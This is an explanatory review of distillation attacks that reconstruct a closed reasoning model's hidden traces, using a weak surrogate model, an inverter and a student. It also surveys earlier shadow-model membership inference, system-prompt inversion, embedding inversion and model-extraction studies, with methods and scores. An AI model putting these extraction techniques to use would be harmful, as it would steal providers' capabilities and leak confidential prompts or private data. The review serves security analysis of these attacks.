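# Can a weak surrogate model supply the training data for stealing a stronger model's capabilities?

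## The attack, the models in it and what "enough" means

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Usually, a large model answers many questions, and a smaller one trains on the answers until it produces similar ones. Companies distill their own models to sell cheaper versions. An outsider can also distill any model that takes questions over the internet, and so copy abilities that somebody else paid to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses and alleges that three rival laboratories copied from its Claude models this way.

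Many of the strongest language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, but the companies that sell access to them mostly hide it. That reasoning is usually better training material than the answers alone. In some attacks, the attacker trains a helper model on the visible reasoning of a weaker model, the surrogate, and then uses the helper to write plausible reasoning for the strong model's answers. Whether a weak surrogate is enough depends on its role in the attack and on what "enough" means.

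### Why the reasoning is valuable, and why companies hide it

Researchers have long observed that training on a model's outputs can work better than training on correct answers alone. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a speech recogniser on 3% of its usual data. Trained with ordinary labels, it classified 44.5% of the test frames correctly. Trained with the probabilities that a fully trained model assigned to every possible label, it classified 57.0% correctly, close to the 58.9% achieved with the whole data set. Companies that sell language models mostly provide text rather than full probabilities, so outsiders who distil these models usually have to train on text.

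An attacker would most like to have the reasoning trace, the long step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, describes how the model learns in training to correct its own mistakes, break a hard step into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. The trace contains this work, but the finished answer shows very little of it.

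*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compared training on a model's answers alone with training on its traces and answers. The outputs came from DeepSeek's R1, a large reasoning model whose traces anyone can read. Zhang and colleagues used R1's outputs for 10,000 questions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, Qwen scored 28.3% before this training, 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone, and 43.7% after training on R1's traces and answers. On MATH500, a test of competition mathematics, the traces raised the score only from 71.2% to 72.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned the model for that test.

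*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument in the same direction. It proves, for a stylised search task, that a model fine-tuned on a trained reasoner's traces learns that reasoner's efficient search, so the computation it needs per answer doesn't grow exponentially. The proof relies on traces that include the backtracking, which a polished solution leaves out.

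Fear of copying is only one reason to hide traces. OpenAI wanted to monitor o1's reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation of the user, so it chose not to train the trace to follow its content policies. It did not want users to see the unpolished result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI's later *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring among several layers of defence. Zhang and colleagues add that traces can reveal confidential instructions or private information.

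Users instead get the answer and, from some providers, a reasoning summary, which is a short account of the trace. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the summary as a compromise between openness towards users and defence against distillation. Summaries are not always very short. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Zhang and colleagues found a median of about 592 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden trace. They worked out the trace's length from the token counts that OpenAI reports for billing.

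### Four models and one exercise

The attack involves four roles. The *victim* is the stronger closed model whose capabilities the attacker wants. The *surrogate* is a model that the attacker can run with full access, including to its traces, and that stands in for the victim while the attacker gathers training data. The *inverter* is a model that learns to reconstruct another model's hidden traces from its output. The *student* is the attacker's own model, which is meant to acquire the stolen capability.

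Zhang and colleagues include an exercise that shows how these fit together. The task is to find the number k for which ka + b is parallel to a − 3b, given the vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2).

The victim, GPT-5.4 mini, solves the exercise with its reasoning hidden. It returns k = −1/3 with a few lines of algebra: ka + b is (k − 3, 2k + 2), a − 3b is (10, −4), and the two must be proportional, which gives an equation for k. It also returns a summary that names the steps but contains no numbers.

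The surrogate never receives this exercise. It answers other questions from the same public collection, and the attacker stores each question with the surrogate's full trace and answer. An invented example is to find the k that makes (k, 3) parallel to (2, 6). The stored trace would include all the surrogate's trial and error before it reached k = 1. An auxiliary model then shortens each trace into an imitation of the victim's summaries, because OpenAI has not published how it produces the real ones.

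From these files the inverter learns to produce a trace from a question, an answer and a summary. In the next step, called trace inversion, the attacker gives it the vector exercise with GPT-5.4 mini's answer and summary. The inverter produces a long monologue that restates the problem, sets ka + b equal to λ(a − 3b), and towards the end checks whether λ can be negative (it can, since opposite directions count). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the hidden trace contained such a check. The student then trains on the exercise followed by the monologue and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, along with thousands of other examples made the same way.

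In this exercise the mathematics came from the victim, whose visible answer already contained a short derivation. The surrogate provided examples of how a short solution expands into long working. This is the main reason to think a weak surrogate might be enough. It doesn't have to be able to solve the victim's problems, as long as its traces show what the working behind a solution looks like. A weak surrogate seems less likely to be enough for a hard problem with a terse answer, because the inverter has to supply steps that the victim did not show and that the surrogate may never have managed on any problem.

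### Three places where a model can be weak

In a headline such as "small model steals reasoning from a large one", the "small model" could be the surrogate, the inverter, or the student. Published studies differ in which of these models they vary.

Zhang and colleagues test a weak surrogate, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Weak), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1. It scores 32.6% on JEEBench, against 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. The gap is much smaller on MATH500, 81.4% against 91.4%, so even this surrogate is weak mainly on some kinds of problem. Their inverter is larger than the surrogate, with 7 billion parameters.

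In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a small inverter and a smaller student, but draw their traces from four families of open models. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trains the inverter on traces from Qwen3.8-Max, which he calls the strongest model in the student's own family. Javaheri and colleagues use a small off-the-shelf model, with no training for the task, to expand the victim's summaries into traces, so they need no surrogate.

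| Study | Surrogate that supplied traces | Inverter | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Weak; R1 for comparison | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Shen and colleagues | models from the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen families | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base |
| Wang | Qwen3.8-Max | a Qwen model, fine-tuned | Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
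| Javaheri and colleagues | none | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as released | Llama-3.2-3B-Base |

Of these four, only the experiments with R1-Weak test whether a weak surrogate is enough. If a 4-billion-parameter inverter works well after training on good traces from several model families, that is evidence about how large an inverter needs to be, but it doesn't show how well an inverter works when trained on poor traces.

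A weak student also complicates matters because it is easy to improve. Shen and colleagues' student scored 0.2% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, before training and about 50% afterwards. Guessing would have scored well above 0.2%, so the untrained model was presumably not giving answers in a form the scorer could read, and some unknown part of the 50-point gain comes from learning that form.

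### What would count as enough

*Fidelity* is how closely a reconstructed trace resembles the victim's real one. Researchers measure it by counting shared words and phrases, or by using another language model to judge which of two reconstructions is closer to the original. Both methods require the original trace, so researchers mostly use open models as victims. Fidelity is different from looking genuine. Wang had a judge model rate how likely traces were to be real output from the Qwen family, and his generated traces averaged 0.68, compared with 0.66 for real ones. This score measures style, so a trace could score well even if it had nothing in common with what the victim wrote.

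*Teaching value* is how much a student's test scores rise when it trains on the reconstructed traces. The attack passes on this standard if the student ends up better than any model the attacker could have had without the victim. Those models include at least the untouched student (the model before the attacker trains it) and a student trained directly on the surrogate's traces, which the attacker already has. Comparison with a student trained only on the victim's answers is also useful, but it measures only what the inverter adds once the attacker has paid for those answers.

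*Capability recovered* is the share of the distance between the untouched student and the victim that training closes:

share recovered = (trained student − untouched student) ÷ (victim − untouched student)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim scores 90% on a test and the student scores 30% before training on any traces. Training on the surrogate's own traces raises the student's score to 31%. Training instead on the reconstructed traces, which share four-fifths of their words with the real ones, raises it to 36%. Fidelity looks high, and teaching value is positive, at 5 points over the best alternative. But the share recovered is only 6 ÷ 60, or 10%, which is too little to say that the attacker has obtained the victim's ability.

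The vector exercise shows how this can happen. Deleting every λ from a faithful trace leaves the equation ka + b = a − 3b, which no k satisfies, followed by the answer k = −1/3. Nearly every word still matches the original and the answer is correct, but the trace no longer contains the one idea that solves the problem.

Correct and sensible-looking traces can also be poor training data in practice. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the correct answer in the prompt and a request to reach it. They kept only solutions that ended correctly, and trained one copy of the model on each set. On MATH500, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the other scored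 78.9%. An inverter always has the answer in its input, so the same concern applies, though probably less strongly. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the request to argue towards the answer; when the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the loss was about one point. An inverter trained on a surrogate's genuine traces also learns to imitate reasoning that the surrogate produced without knowing the answer.

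Traces that are not the victim's may even train a student better than the victim's own. Wang kept the questions and answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 fixed and replaced its real traces with generated ones. The student's score rose from 64.6% to 68.3% on one coding test and from 52.4% to 59.5% on another. These are single training runs by one researcher, who offers such traces as a service. On the first test, the student trained on real traces had also swung from 66% to 34% and back between checkpoints, so a difference of under 4 points there means little. Still, measuring a trace's fidelity to the original is a poor substitute for testing a student trained on it. Zhang and colleagues treat fidelity as a secondary measurement, and *RECAST* (2026), which describes another reconstruction method, calls the rebuilt trace a proxy and judges it partly by its usefulness in training. Conversely, Shen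 and colleagues point out that a better student does not prove that anyone has recovered the original reasoning.

Capability recovered is the most demanding of the three standards, and a low share is not always due to the surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen student on R1's actual traces, it scored 43.7% on JEEBench, compared with 87.1% for R1. That closed only 26% of the gap, even though no traces were reconstructed. The student's size, 7 billion parameters, and its 10,000 training examples also limit what it can learn. When the victim is an open model, researchers can measure this limit by training a student on the victim's actual traces. This real-trace reference helps separate what the reconstruction lost from what the student could not have learned anyway. It is not a strict ceiling, since students trained on reconstructed traces sometimes beat it.

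### The checks, in order

Someone who has to judge whether a weak surrogate is enough can take the claim apart as follows.

1. Have attackers succeeded with stand-in models before, when the hidden thing was a prompt or a text instead of a trace?
2. Does an inverter trained on a weak surrogate's traces still work on the outputs of a stronger victim, and how close are its traces to the real ones where anyone can compare?
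3. Does a student trained on those traces beat the untouched student, and also a student trained on the surrogate's traces directly?
4. How much does the result change when only the surrogate changes, to a stronger model or to several different ones?
5. Attackers may go on to train the student by reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems with checkable answers. Does a crude reconstruction then do as well as a good one?
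6. What does the attack cost in queries, money and computing, and how does that compare with other ways of getting the same student?
7. Which defences still work against an attacker who never needed the hidden trace, and builds everything from answers that the provider has to give its customers anyway?

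## Earlier attacks trained on stand-in models

Trace inversion belongs to an older family of attacks in which the attacker trains a helper using one model and then uses it on another. The attacker wants something the victim's owner keeps secret, such as a prompt or the contents of a training set, and so has no solved examples to train the helper on. A model the attacker controls can produce as many as needed. Most of the work below predates 2025 and concerns models that are long obsolete, so its scores are outdated, but the conditions under which a helper still worked on a different model remain informative.

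### Shadow models

The best-known early case is membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record, such as one patient's hospital stay, was in a classifier's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that classifiers often behave differently on their own training records, which shows in the probabilities they assign to the possible classes. To learn to recognize this difference, an attacker needs many outputs labeled "in the training data" or "not in it", and only the classifier's owner can label them.

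Shokri and colleagues got around this by training several classifiers of their own, called shadow models, to behave like the victim. They had chosen each shadow's training data, so they knew which records it had trained on. They ran the shadows on records from inside and outside the training sets, and stored the resulting probabilities with each record's true class and a label showing whether the shadow had trained on it. An attack model learned from these examples to tell the two kinds of record apart, without any labeled examples from the victim. They then applied it to the victim's probabilities. The attack works only if the victim's probabilities differ between training records and other records in much the same way as the shadows' do.

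For classifiers trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's training service and 74% on Amazon's. Accuracy on Google's service was still 90% when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic records. Neither company disclosed its training algorithm, but Shokri and colleagues could train their shadow models on the same services. The shadow models were therefore roughly as capable as the victim, which makes them a poor precedent for a weak surrogate.

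*ML-Leaks* (2018) describes a later version of the attack that needs only one shadow model, and another in which the attacker doesn't know the victim's structure. According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), a simple threshold rule was almost as accurate as the shadow-model attack. Perhaps the attack model had little to learn from the shadow models beyond one simple difference that many classifiers share, which would explain why it transferred so readily to the victim.

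### Inverters for hidden prompts

Trace inversion descends more directly from attempts to recover hidden prompts. Many applications built on a language model put confidential instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to recover prompts from next-token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the prompt influences all of these probabilities, even the tiny ones. Morris and colleagues ran more than two million prompts through Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and recorded the probabilities it computed after each one. They then trained a small inverter, with 222 million parameters, to write the prompt from the probabilities.

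The inverter's score is token F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered tokens that occur in the true prompt) and recall (the share of the true prompt's tokens that the inverter recovered). The inverter scored 77.7 on new prompts to Llama 2 7B. Without further training, it scored 54.9 on the 13B version and 53.0 on the 70B version. An inverter for the 7B chat model fell further, from 75.8 to 43.6 on the 13B chat model and 43.1 on the 70B one. Those scores are still well above the 25.4 that GPT-4 reached on the 7B chat model after seeing a few worked examples.

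A recovered prompt can overlap heavily with the original and still have the wrong content. One hidden prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* appeared. The inverter, tested on the model it was trained for, returned the same question but with J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

The victim's size seems to have mattered little. Scores on the 70-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models differ by less than 2 points. When Morris and colleagues trained separate inverters for several sizes of GPT-2, an older family of models, all of them did about equally well. An inverter lost more than 20 points when moved to any other model, even one from the same family with the same vocabulary, and how much larger that model was made hardly any difference. This is mildly good news for someone with a weak surrogate,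 although a prompt is easier to recover than a trace in this respect, since the victim needs no special ability to receive a prompt.

Many services don't reveal next-token probabilities. Two years before their paper on trace inversion, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) presented an inverter that uses only text, output2prompt, in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. It takes 64 answers that a model has given to the same hidden prompt. They trained it on 30,000 prompts with answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then applied it unchanged to three models from other companies. It scored 79.5 on the Llama model and between 57.7 and 61.5 on the other three. When the hidden prompt was a question about who the Japanese god of the sea is, the inverter produced almost the same question from GPT-3.5's answers. From the answers of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, it produced a multiple-choice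 question with Poseidon as the first option.

A second version, for system prompts, is closer to the weak-surrogate case. Zhang and colleagues trained it on outputs from GPT-3.5, partly because GPT-4 cost much more to query. Token F1 was 74.7 on GPT-3.5 and 61.1 on GPT-4. The score hardly fell on Mixtral 8x22B but dropped to 52.6 on Qwen1.5 110B, though both are large open models from the same period. The victim's strength can't explain a gap that large, and Zhang and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

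The output2prompt paper describes the transfer as robust, mainly because cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, stayed above 92 out of 100 on every new model. That isn't enough to establish robustness, because cosine similarity can be high even when few words match. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5's attempts had a cosine similarity of 78 with a token F1, a measure of word overlap, of only 19. Output2prompt recovered 21% of prompts word for word on Llama 2, but only 9% on GPT-3.5 and 6% on Gemma. A paraphrase of an app's instructions may be good enough for someone who wants to clone the app, so the right measure depends on the attacker's purpose.

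*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) went back to using probabilities, but in a compressed form. Just before its output, a language model has an internal state *h*, a list of *D* numbers. It multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the probabilities are computed from *h*, they contain no more information than *h* does, even though *V* is usually far larger than *D*. Slightly more than *D* of the probabilities are therefore enough to reconstruct *h* up to a linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 numbers instead of 100,277. The smaller input lets the inverter use the probabilities for 16 or more successive tokens, whereas the 2023 inverter used them for only one.

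The new inverter was a large improvement on the model it was trained on, Llama 2 7B Chat, where it scored 84.2 and recovered 40.5% of the prompts exactly. Longer sequences raised exact recovery to 51%. The inverter outperformed output2prompt on that model but did much worse than output2prompt after transfer to other models.

| Inverter | What it reads | Trained on | Token F1 at home | Token F1 on other models |
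|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | probabilities for one token | Llama 2 7B | 77.7 | Llama 2 13B: 54.9; Llama 2 70B: 53.0 |
| Morris and colleagues | probabilities for one token | Llama 2 7B Chat | 75.8 | Llama 2 13B Chat: 43.6; Llama 2 70B Chat: 43.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 (user prompts) | 64 text outputs | Llama 2 7B Chat | 79.5 | GPT-3.5: 61.5; Mistral 7B: 61.0; Gemma 2B: 57.7 |
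| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 (system prompts) | 64 text outputs | GPT-3.5 | 74.7 | Mixtral 8x22B: 74.5; Llama 3 70B: 69.2; GPT-4: 61.1; Qwen1.5 110B: 52.6 |
| Nazir and colleagues | probabilities for 16 tokens | Llama 2 7B Chat | 84.2 | Llama 2 13B: 47.4; Mistral 7B: 37.7 |

### What an inverter loses on an unfamiliar model

An inverter that takes probabilities as input depends on the vocabulary. The 2023 inverter takes exactly 32,000 numbers in a fixed order, so it can only move to models that divide text into the same tokens, which in practice means models of the same family. Nazir and colleagues got around this by using only the tokens that the two models share. Llama 2 shares 24,184 of its tokens with Mistral's model and 9,651 with Llama 3. They take the new model's log-probabilities for the shared tokens and use least squares to find the Llama 2 internal state that would come closest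 to producing them. They then give the inverter the probabilities Llama 2 would produce from that state.

The method runs, but it scored 37.7 on Mistral 7B, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. Nazir and colleagues suggest that their inverter had become too specific to its source model. Probabilities contain a lot of detail, some of it peculiar to one model, and an inverter that learns to use those peculiarities does better on that model but worse on others. Text contains much less information, so an inverter that reads only text has to rely on features that other models' outputs also have.

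They offer this as speculation, and the least-squares conversion could also account for the loss, since it is only approximate. The older results count somewhat against that explanation, because the 2023 inverter needed no conversion within the Llama 2 family and still lost 32 points on the chat models. But nobody has separated the two causes in an experiment. If their suggestion is right, it favours trace inversion, where the inverter reads only text.

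Changing the hidden prompts reduced output2prompt's accuracy more than changing the model did. Zhang and colleagues kept Llama 2 Chat as the victim and tested output2prompt on ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that real people had typed into ChatGPT. Token F1 fell from 79.5 to 29.5, more than twice the drop from any change of model. On Unnatural Instructions, a collection written by a language model, it was 36.0. Further training on a small number of examples from the new collection raised the score to 42.9 on ShareGPT and 65.8 on Unnatural Instructions. The system-prompt inverter had the same weakness. GPT-3.5 had written its training prompts from the names and descriptions of real apps, and the inverter scored only 37.6 on the actual prompts of apps in OpenAI's store. An attacker would therefore benefit from having the surrogate answer the same sort of questions that the victim will answer.

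Output format also matters. For system prompts, Zhang and colleagues sent every model the same four ordinary requests, each for a numbered list of 16 short items, so the inverter always received text in a familiar format. They did not test other formats. They did vary the length of the hidden prompts, but this had little effect on the length of the inverter's reconstructions. The inverter had trained on prompts of around 200 tokens. Its reconstructions averaged 173 tokens when the true prompts averaged 108, and 204 tokens when the true prompts averaged 433. It filled out the short prompts and condensed the long ones, and cosine similarity stayed above 97 throughout. A trace inverter with a similar tendency would produce traces as long as the surrogate's, regardless of the length of the victim's real traces.

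An inverter can't reliably recover parts of a prompt that don't affect the output. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes a chatbot a historical analyst until the user types a certain keyword, after which it becomes a futurist. If the user never types the keyword, the chatbot answers only as the analyst, and the inverter can reconstruct only that half of the prompt. Nazir and colleagues observed that models tend to echo their prompts. Base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, often repeat the prompt word for word, while chat models paraphrase it. This helps explain why the inverters do better on base models.

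More outputs also help, up to about 64 per prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes that an attacker who wants a system prompt can query the service repeatedly and collect many outputs, while one who wants another user's prompt may have only one. Trace inversion resembles the second case because the victim model generates a new trace each time the attacker asks the same question, so each hidden trace comes with one answer and at most one summary.

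### Correcting the stand-in with data from the victim

Attackers used prompt inverters on new victims without adjusting them. In a separate line of work, attackers first use data from the victim to correct the stand-in. Much of this work concerns text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Search systems rely on embeddings, and companies often store them with outside database services, believing that nobody can recover the original text from the numbers.

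Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, consider an attacker who cannot query the victim's embedding model but has a few thousand leaked texts and their embeddings. The attacker uses a public embedding model as the surrogate and trains a small adapter on the leaked pairs to convert the surrogate's embeddings into imitations of the victim's. To improve the imitation, the training also preserves how similar the texts in a batch are to each other, and adjusts the surrogate until a second network can't distinguish its embeddings from the real ones. The attacker then embeds a large amount of other text with the corrected surrogate and trains an inverter on these pairs to turn embeddings back into sentences.

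To measure the surrogate's contribution, Huang and colleagues ran the same attack with the victim's actual embeddings in place of the imitations, and treated the result as an upper bound. The surrogate attack reached about half of that bound with 2,000 leaked pairs, about 77% with 8,000, and all of it with 16,000. The bound was modest, at a cosine similarity of roughly 0.62 between recovered and original texts, where 1 is a perfect match; the surrogate attack scored 0.48 with 8,000 pairs. The attack did much better on clinical notes cut to their first sentence, where it recovered the patient's age in 99% of cases and the disease in 79%. An inverter trained on the leaked pairs alone recovered the age in 8% and the disease in 19%.

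The choice of surrogate hardly mattered. For each of three victims, including an OpenAI model, switching surrogates changed the result by less than 2 percentage points, and a surrogate identical to the victim had no consistent advantage. Correction mattered more. Against one victim, with 8,000 leaked pairs, an inverter reached a similarity of 0.33 without a surrogate, 0.41 with an uncorrected surrogate, and 0.49 with a corrected one.

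Later attacks need far less data from the victim. *LAGO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on ALGEN, in which the attacker trains an inverter once, on embeddings from the attacker's own model, and then uses a single matrix to convert the victim's embeddings into that model's format. ALGEN chooses the matrix *M* that makes *E*<sub>V</sub>*M* as close as possible to *E*<sub>A</sub>, where *E*<sub>V</sub> and *E*<sub>A</sub> are the victim's and the attacker's embeddings of the same known texts. LAGO estimates these matrices for several languages together and keeps those of similar languages close to each other. It works with as few as ten samples per language, and the texts it recovers have 10 to 20% higher word overlap with the originals than ALGEN's.

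A stand-in can also learn from very sparse output. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, attacked face-recognition models that return only a name, with no probabilities. They generated artificial faces, had the victim label them, and trained surrogates on the labels. With full access to a surrogate's workings, they then searched for images that it assigned to a given person with high confidence. Most of these images also had a high probability under the victim. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the surrogate learns simple, general patterns first, and the victim is also most confident about faces that fit such patterns. Their attack beat the previous best of its kind by more than 15% on every benchmark they used.

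These attackers all had some real examples from the victim of what they were trying to recover. In embedding inversion, the attacker wants to recover text, and each leaked pair contains a text and its embedding. An attacker on a closed reasoning model can collect any number of questions, answers and summaries, but none of the real reasoning traces behind them. A trace inverter trained on a surrogate therefore can't be corrected using real traces from the victim, and the finding that the choice of surrogate hardly matters may not apply to it.

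### Students trained on a victim's outputs

Other researchers tested only the last step of the attack by training students directly on a victim's outputs. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied services built on BERT, a language model that Google released and companies trained further for single tasks. They sent the victim sentences from Wikipedia and random strings of words, then trained the public version of BERT on its answers.

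On sentiment classification, the victim was 93.1% accurate, the copy trained on Wikipedia sentences 91.4%, and the copy trained on random words 90.1%. On a task that requires finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, the victim scored 90.6, the Wikipedia copy 86.1, and the random-word copy 79.1. Yes-or-no questions were harder to copy. The victim answered 76.1% of them correctly and the copy 66.8%. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. Fifty times as many queries raised the copy to 72.7%, but this was the most expensive of these attacks, at an estimated $516. Withholding probabilities would not have prevented the attacks, since training on labels alone lowered the copies' scores by less than 1 percentage point.

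The question-answering copy scored well but did not closely match its victim. On new Wikipedia-based queries of the kind used in its training, the two models' answers agreed with an F1 score of only 59.2. Reconstructed traces were similarly useful without closely resembling the originals.

The nonsense queries worked largely because the student, like the victim, started from a pretrained BERT and only had to learn the task-specific skills. Krishna and colleagues say the shift to pretrained models made the attack feasible. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) allows the student and the victim to have different architectures, and then uses the student as a stand-in for inferring private attributes.

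Copying a general-purpose chatbot turned out to be much harder. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined open models trained on the outputs of stronger closed ones such as ChatGPT. The open models improved in style, persona and instruction following, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble noticing the difference, so a model could look like a successful copy until someone tested its abilities. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a more powerful base model, but that a competitor with an equally good base model could easily imitate the rest.

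Their student models learned from the finished answers of chatbots that did not yet produce long reasoning traces. In the later experiment with R1, training on answers alone again did not improve the student's problem solving on JEEBench, but training on R1's full traces improved it a great deal.

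## Training an inverter on a weak surrogate and checking its traces

The inverters that recovered hidden prompts lost accuracy on every unfamiliar model, although those that used only text often remained useful. Trace inversion depends on the same kind of transfer but is harder. A prompt inverter could use up to 64 answers to recover a prompt of at most a few hundred tokens, while a trace inverter gets one answer, and perhaps a summary, to reconstruct a trace that can run to thousands of tokens. Most of its output can't be determined from its input, so it has to invent plausible reasoning.

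### From the surrogate's traces to a trained student

In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the inverter is an ordinary language model that trains on the surrogate's stored work. It learns to write the trace *t* when it is given the question *q*, the answer *a* and the imitation summary *s*. Its loss on one example, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood of the trace:

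*L*(θ) = −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*t* | *q*, *a*, *s*) = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *q*, *a*, *s*)

Here θ stands for the inverter's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*t* | *q*, *a*, *s*) is the probability that the inverter writes the trace *t* after reading the question *q*, answer *a* and summary *s*. The trace's *i*-th token is *t*<sub>*i*</sub>. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A token that the inverter gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. If the victim doesn't provide summaries, the attacker leaves *s* out.

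The inverter, with its weights now fixed, then generates traces for the victim's answers to a different set of questions. The student trains on the resulting data and, unlike the inverter, has to produce each trace from the question alone.

The loss doesn't depend on the victim or measure whether the mathematics is correct. It also weights every token equally, so a stock remark about rechecking the result contributes as many terms as a decisive step of the same length. An inverter can therefore lower its loss considerably by learning the form of long reasoning, such as restating the problem, trying small cases, doubting a result, and rechecking it. The surrogate supplies that form, while the victim's answer and summary determine where the trace must end and some of the intermediate points it must reach.

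The inverter also contributes to the reconstructed traces. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the inverter, and even before this training it scores only about 4 points below the weak surrogate, R1-Weak, on JEEBench. When a reconstructed trace contains a correct step that appears in neither the answer nor the summary, the step may come from what Qwen learned before the attack rather than from the surrogate.

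Bayes' rule makes it clearer where a weak surrogate ought to cause trouble. An inverter that minimised its loss perfectly would write each trace as often as the surrogate does in cases where the surrogate ends with the given answer. Leaving out the summary, that probability is

*p*<sub>S</sub>(*t* | *q*, *a*) = *p*<sub>S</sub>(*t* | *q*) × *p*<sub>S</sub>(*a* | *q*, *t*) ÷ *p*<sub>S</sub>(*a* | *q*)

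where *p*<sub>S</sub> denotes the surrogate's own probabilities. The divisor, *p*<sub>S</sub>(*a* | *q*), is how often the surrogate gives the answer *a* to the question *q*. If the surrogate can usually solve the problem, the formula describes its normal working. If it almost never reaches the victim's answer, the divisor is close to zero, and the left-hand side describes a kind of trace of which the attacker has hardly any examples. The inverter will still write something, extrapolating from problems the surrogate could solve, and the procedure has no step that would tell the attacker that this has happened. A detailed summary makes the extrapolation easier, because it gives some of the missing steps.

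### The experiment and its two versions

Zhang and colleagues drew two non-overlapping sets of 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts, a public collection of about 114,000 reasoning problems. The surrogate answered one set and the victim answered the other, so the inverter could not have memorised traces for the victim's questions. Because both sets came from the same collection, there was no change of subject matter, which had hurt prompt inverters more than a change of model. Assuming similar subject matter seems fair, since the attacker chooses both sets.

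To check the reconstructed traces, the researchers needed a victim whose real traces they could read, so they used DeepSeek's R1. They trained one inverter on traces from R1-Weak and another on traces from R1 itself. An attacker couldn't train the second kind against a closed model, but it shows how well the inverter works when the surrogate and victim are the same. As a baseline, they also instructed the released version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reconstruct the traces without training it for the task.

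To imitate a commercial provider's summaries, the auxiliary model condensed each of the surrogate's traces into a few numbered points, keeping insights, decisions and failed attempts that changed the direction of the work, and dropping most routine calculation. The imitation was rough. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the commercial victim's traces were an estimated 4.7 times as long as its summaries, whereas the surrogate's traces were 14.2 times as long as their summaries, so the inverter learned from much sparser summaries than it later received. Zhang and colleagues expect that a better match would improve the attack, so they call their results conservative, which may be right, but they did not test it.

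The tests on R1 probably involved a smaller mismatch. R1 shows its full trace but provides no summaries, so the researchers had to produce them. In one published example, R1's summary is a numbered list like those used in training. If the same auxiliary model wrote both the training summaries and R1's, Zhang and colleagues measured the inverter's fidelity on a style of summary it had been trained on. An attacker targeting a closed model would not have that advantage.

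The victim was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in the March version and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in the May 2026 version, so results quoted for "the commercial victim" can refer to either. R1 outscored both on JEEBench, the older model by about 5 points and the newer one by 2. Some results that involve only open models also changed between versions. For example, a student trained on R1's real traces scored 79.8% on MATH500 in the March version and 72.2% in the May version. The text and tables also don't match in places. One student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is 11.1% in the March text but 8.8% in the table. The May tables are the better guide where they differ from the March version or the text.

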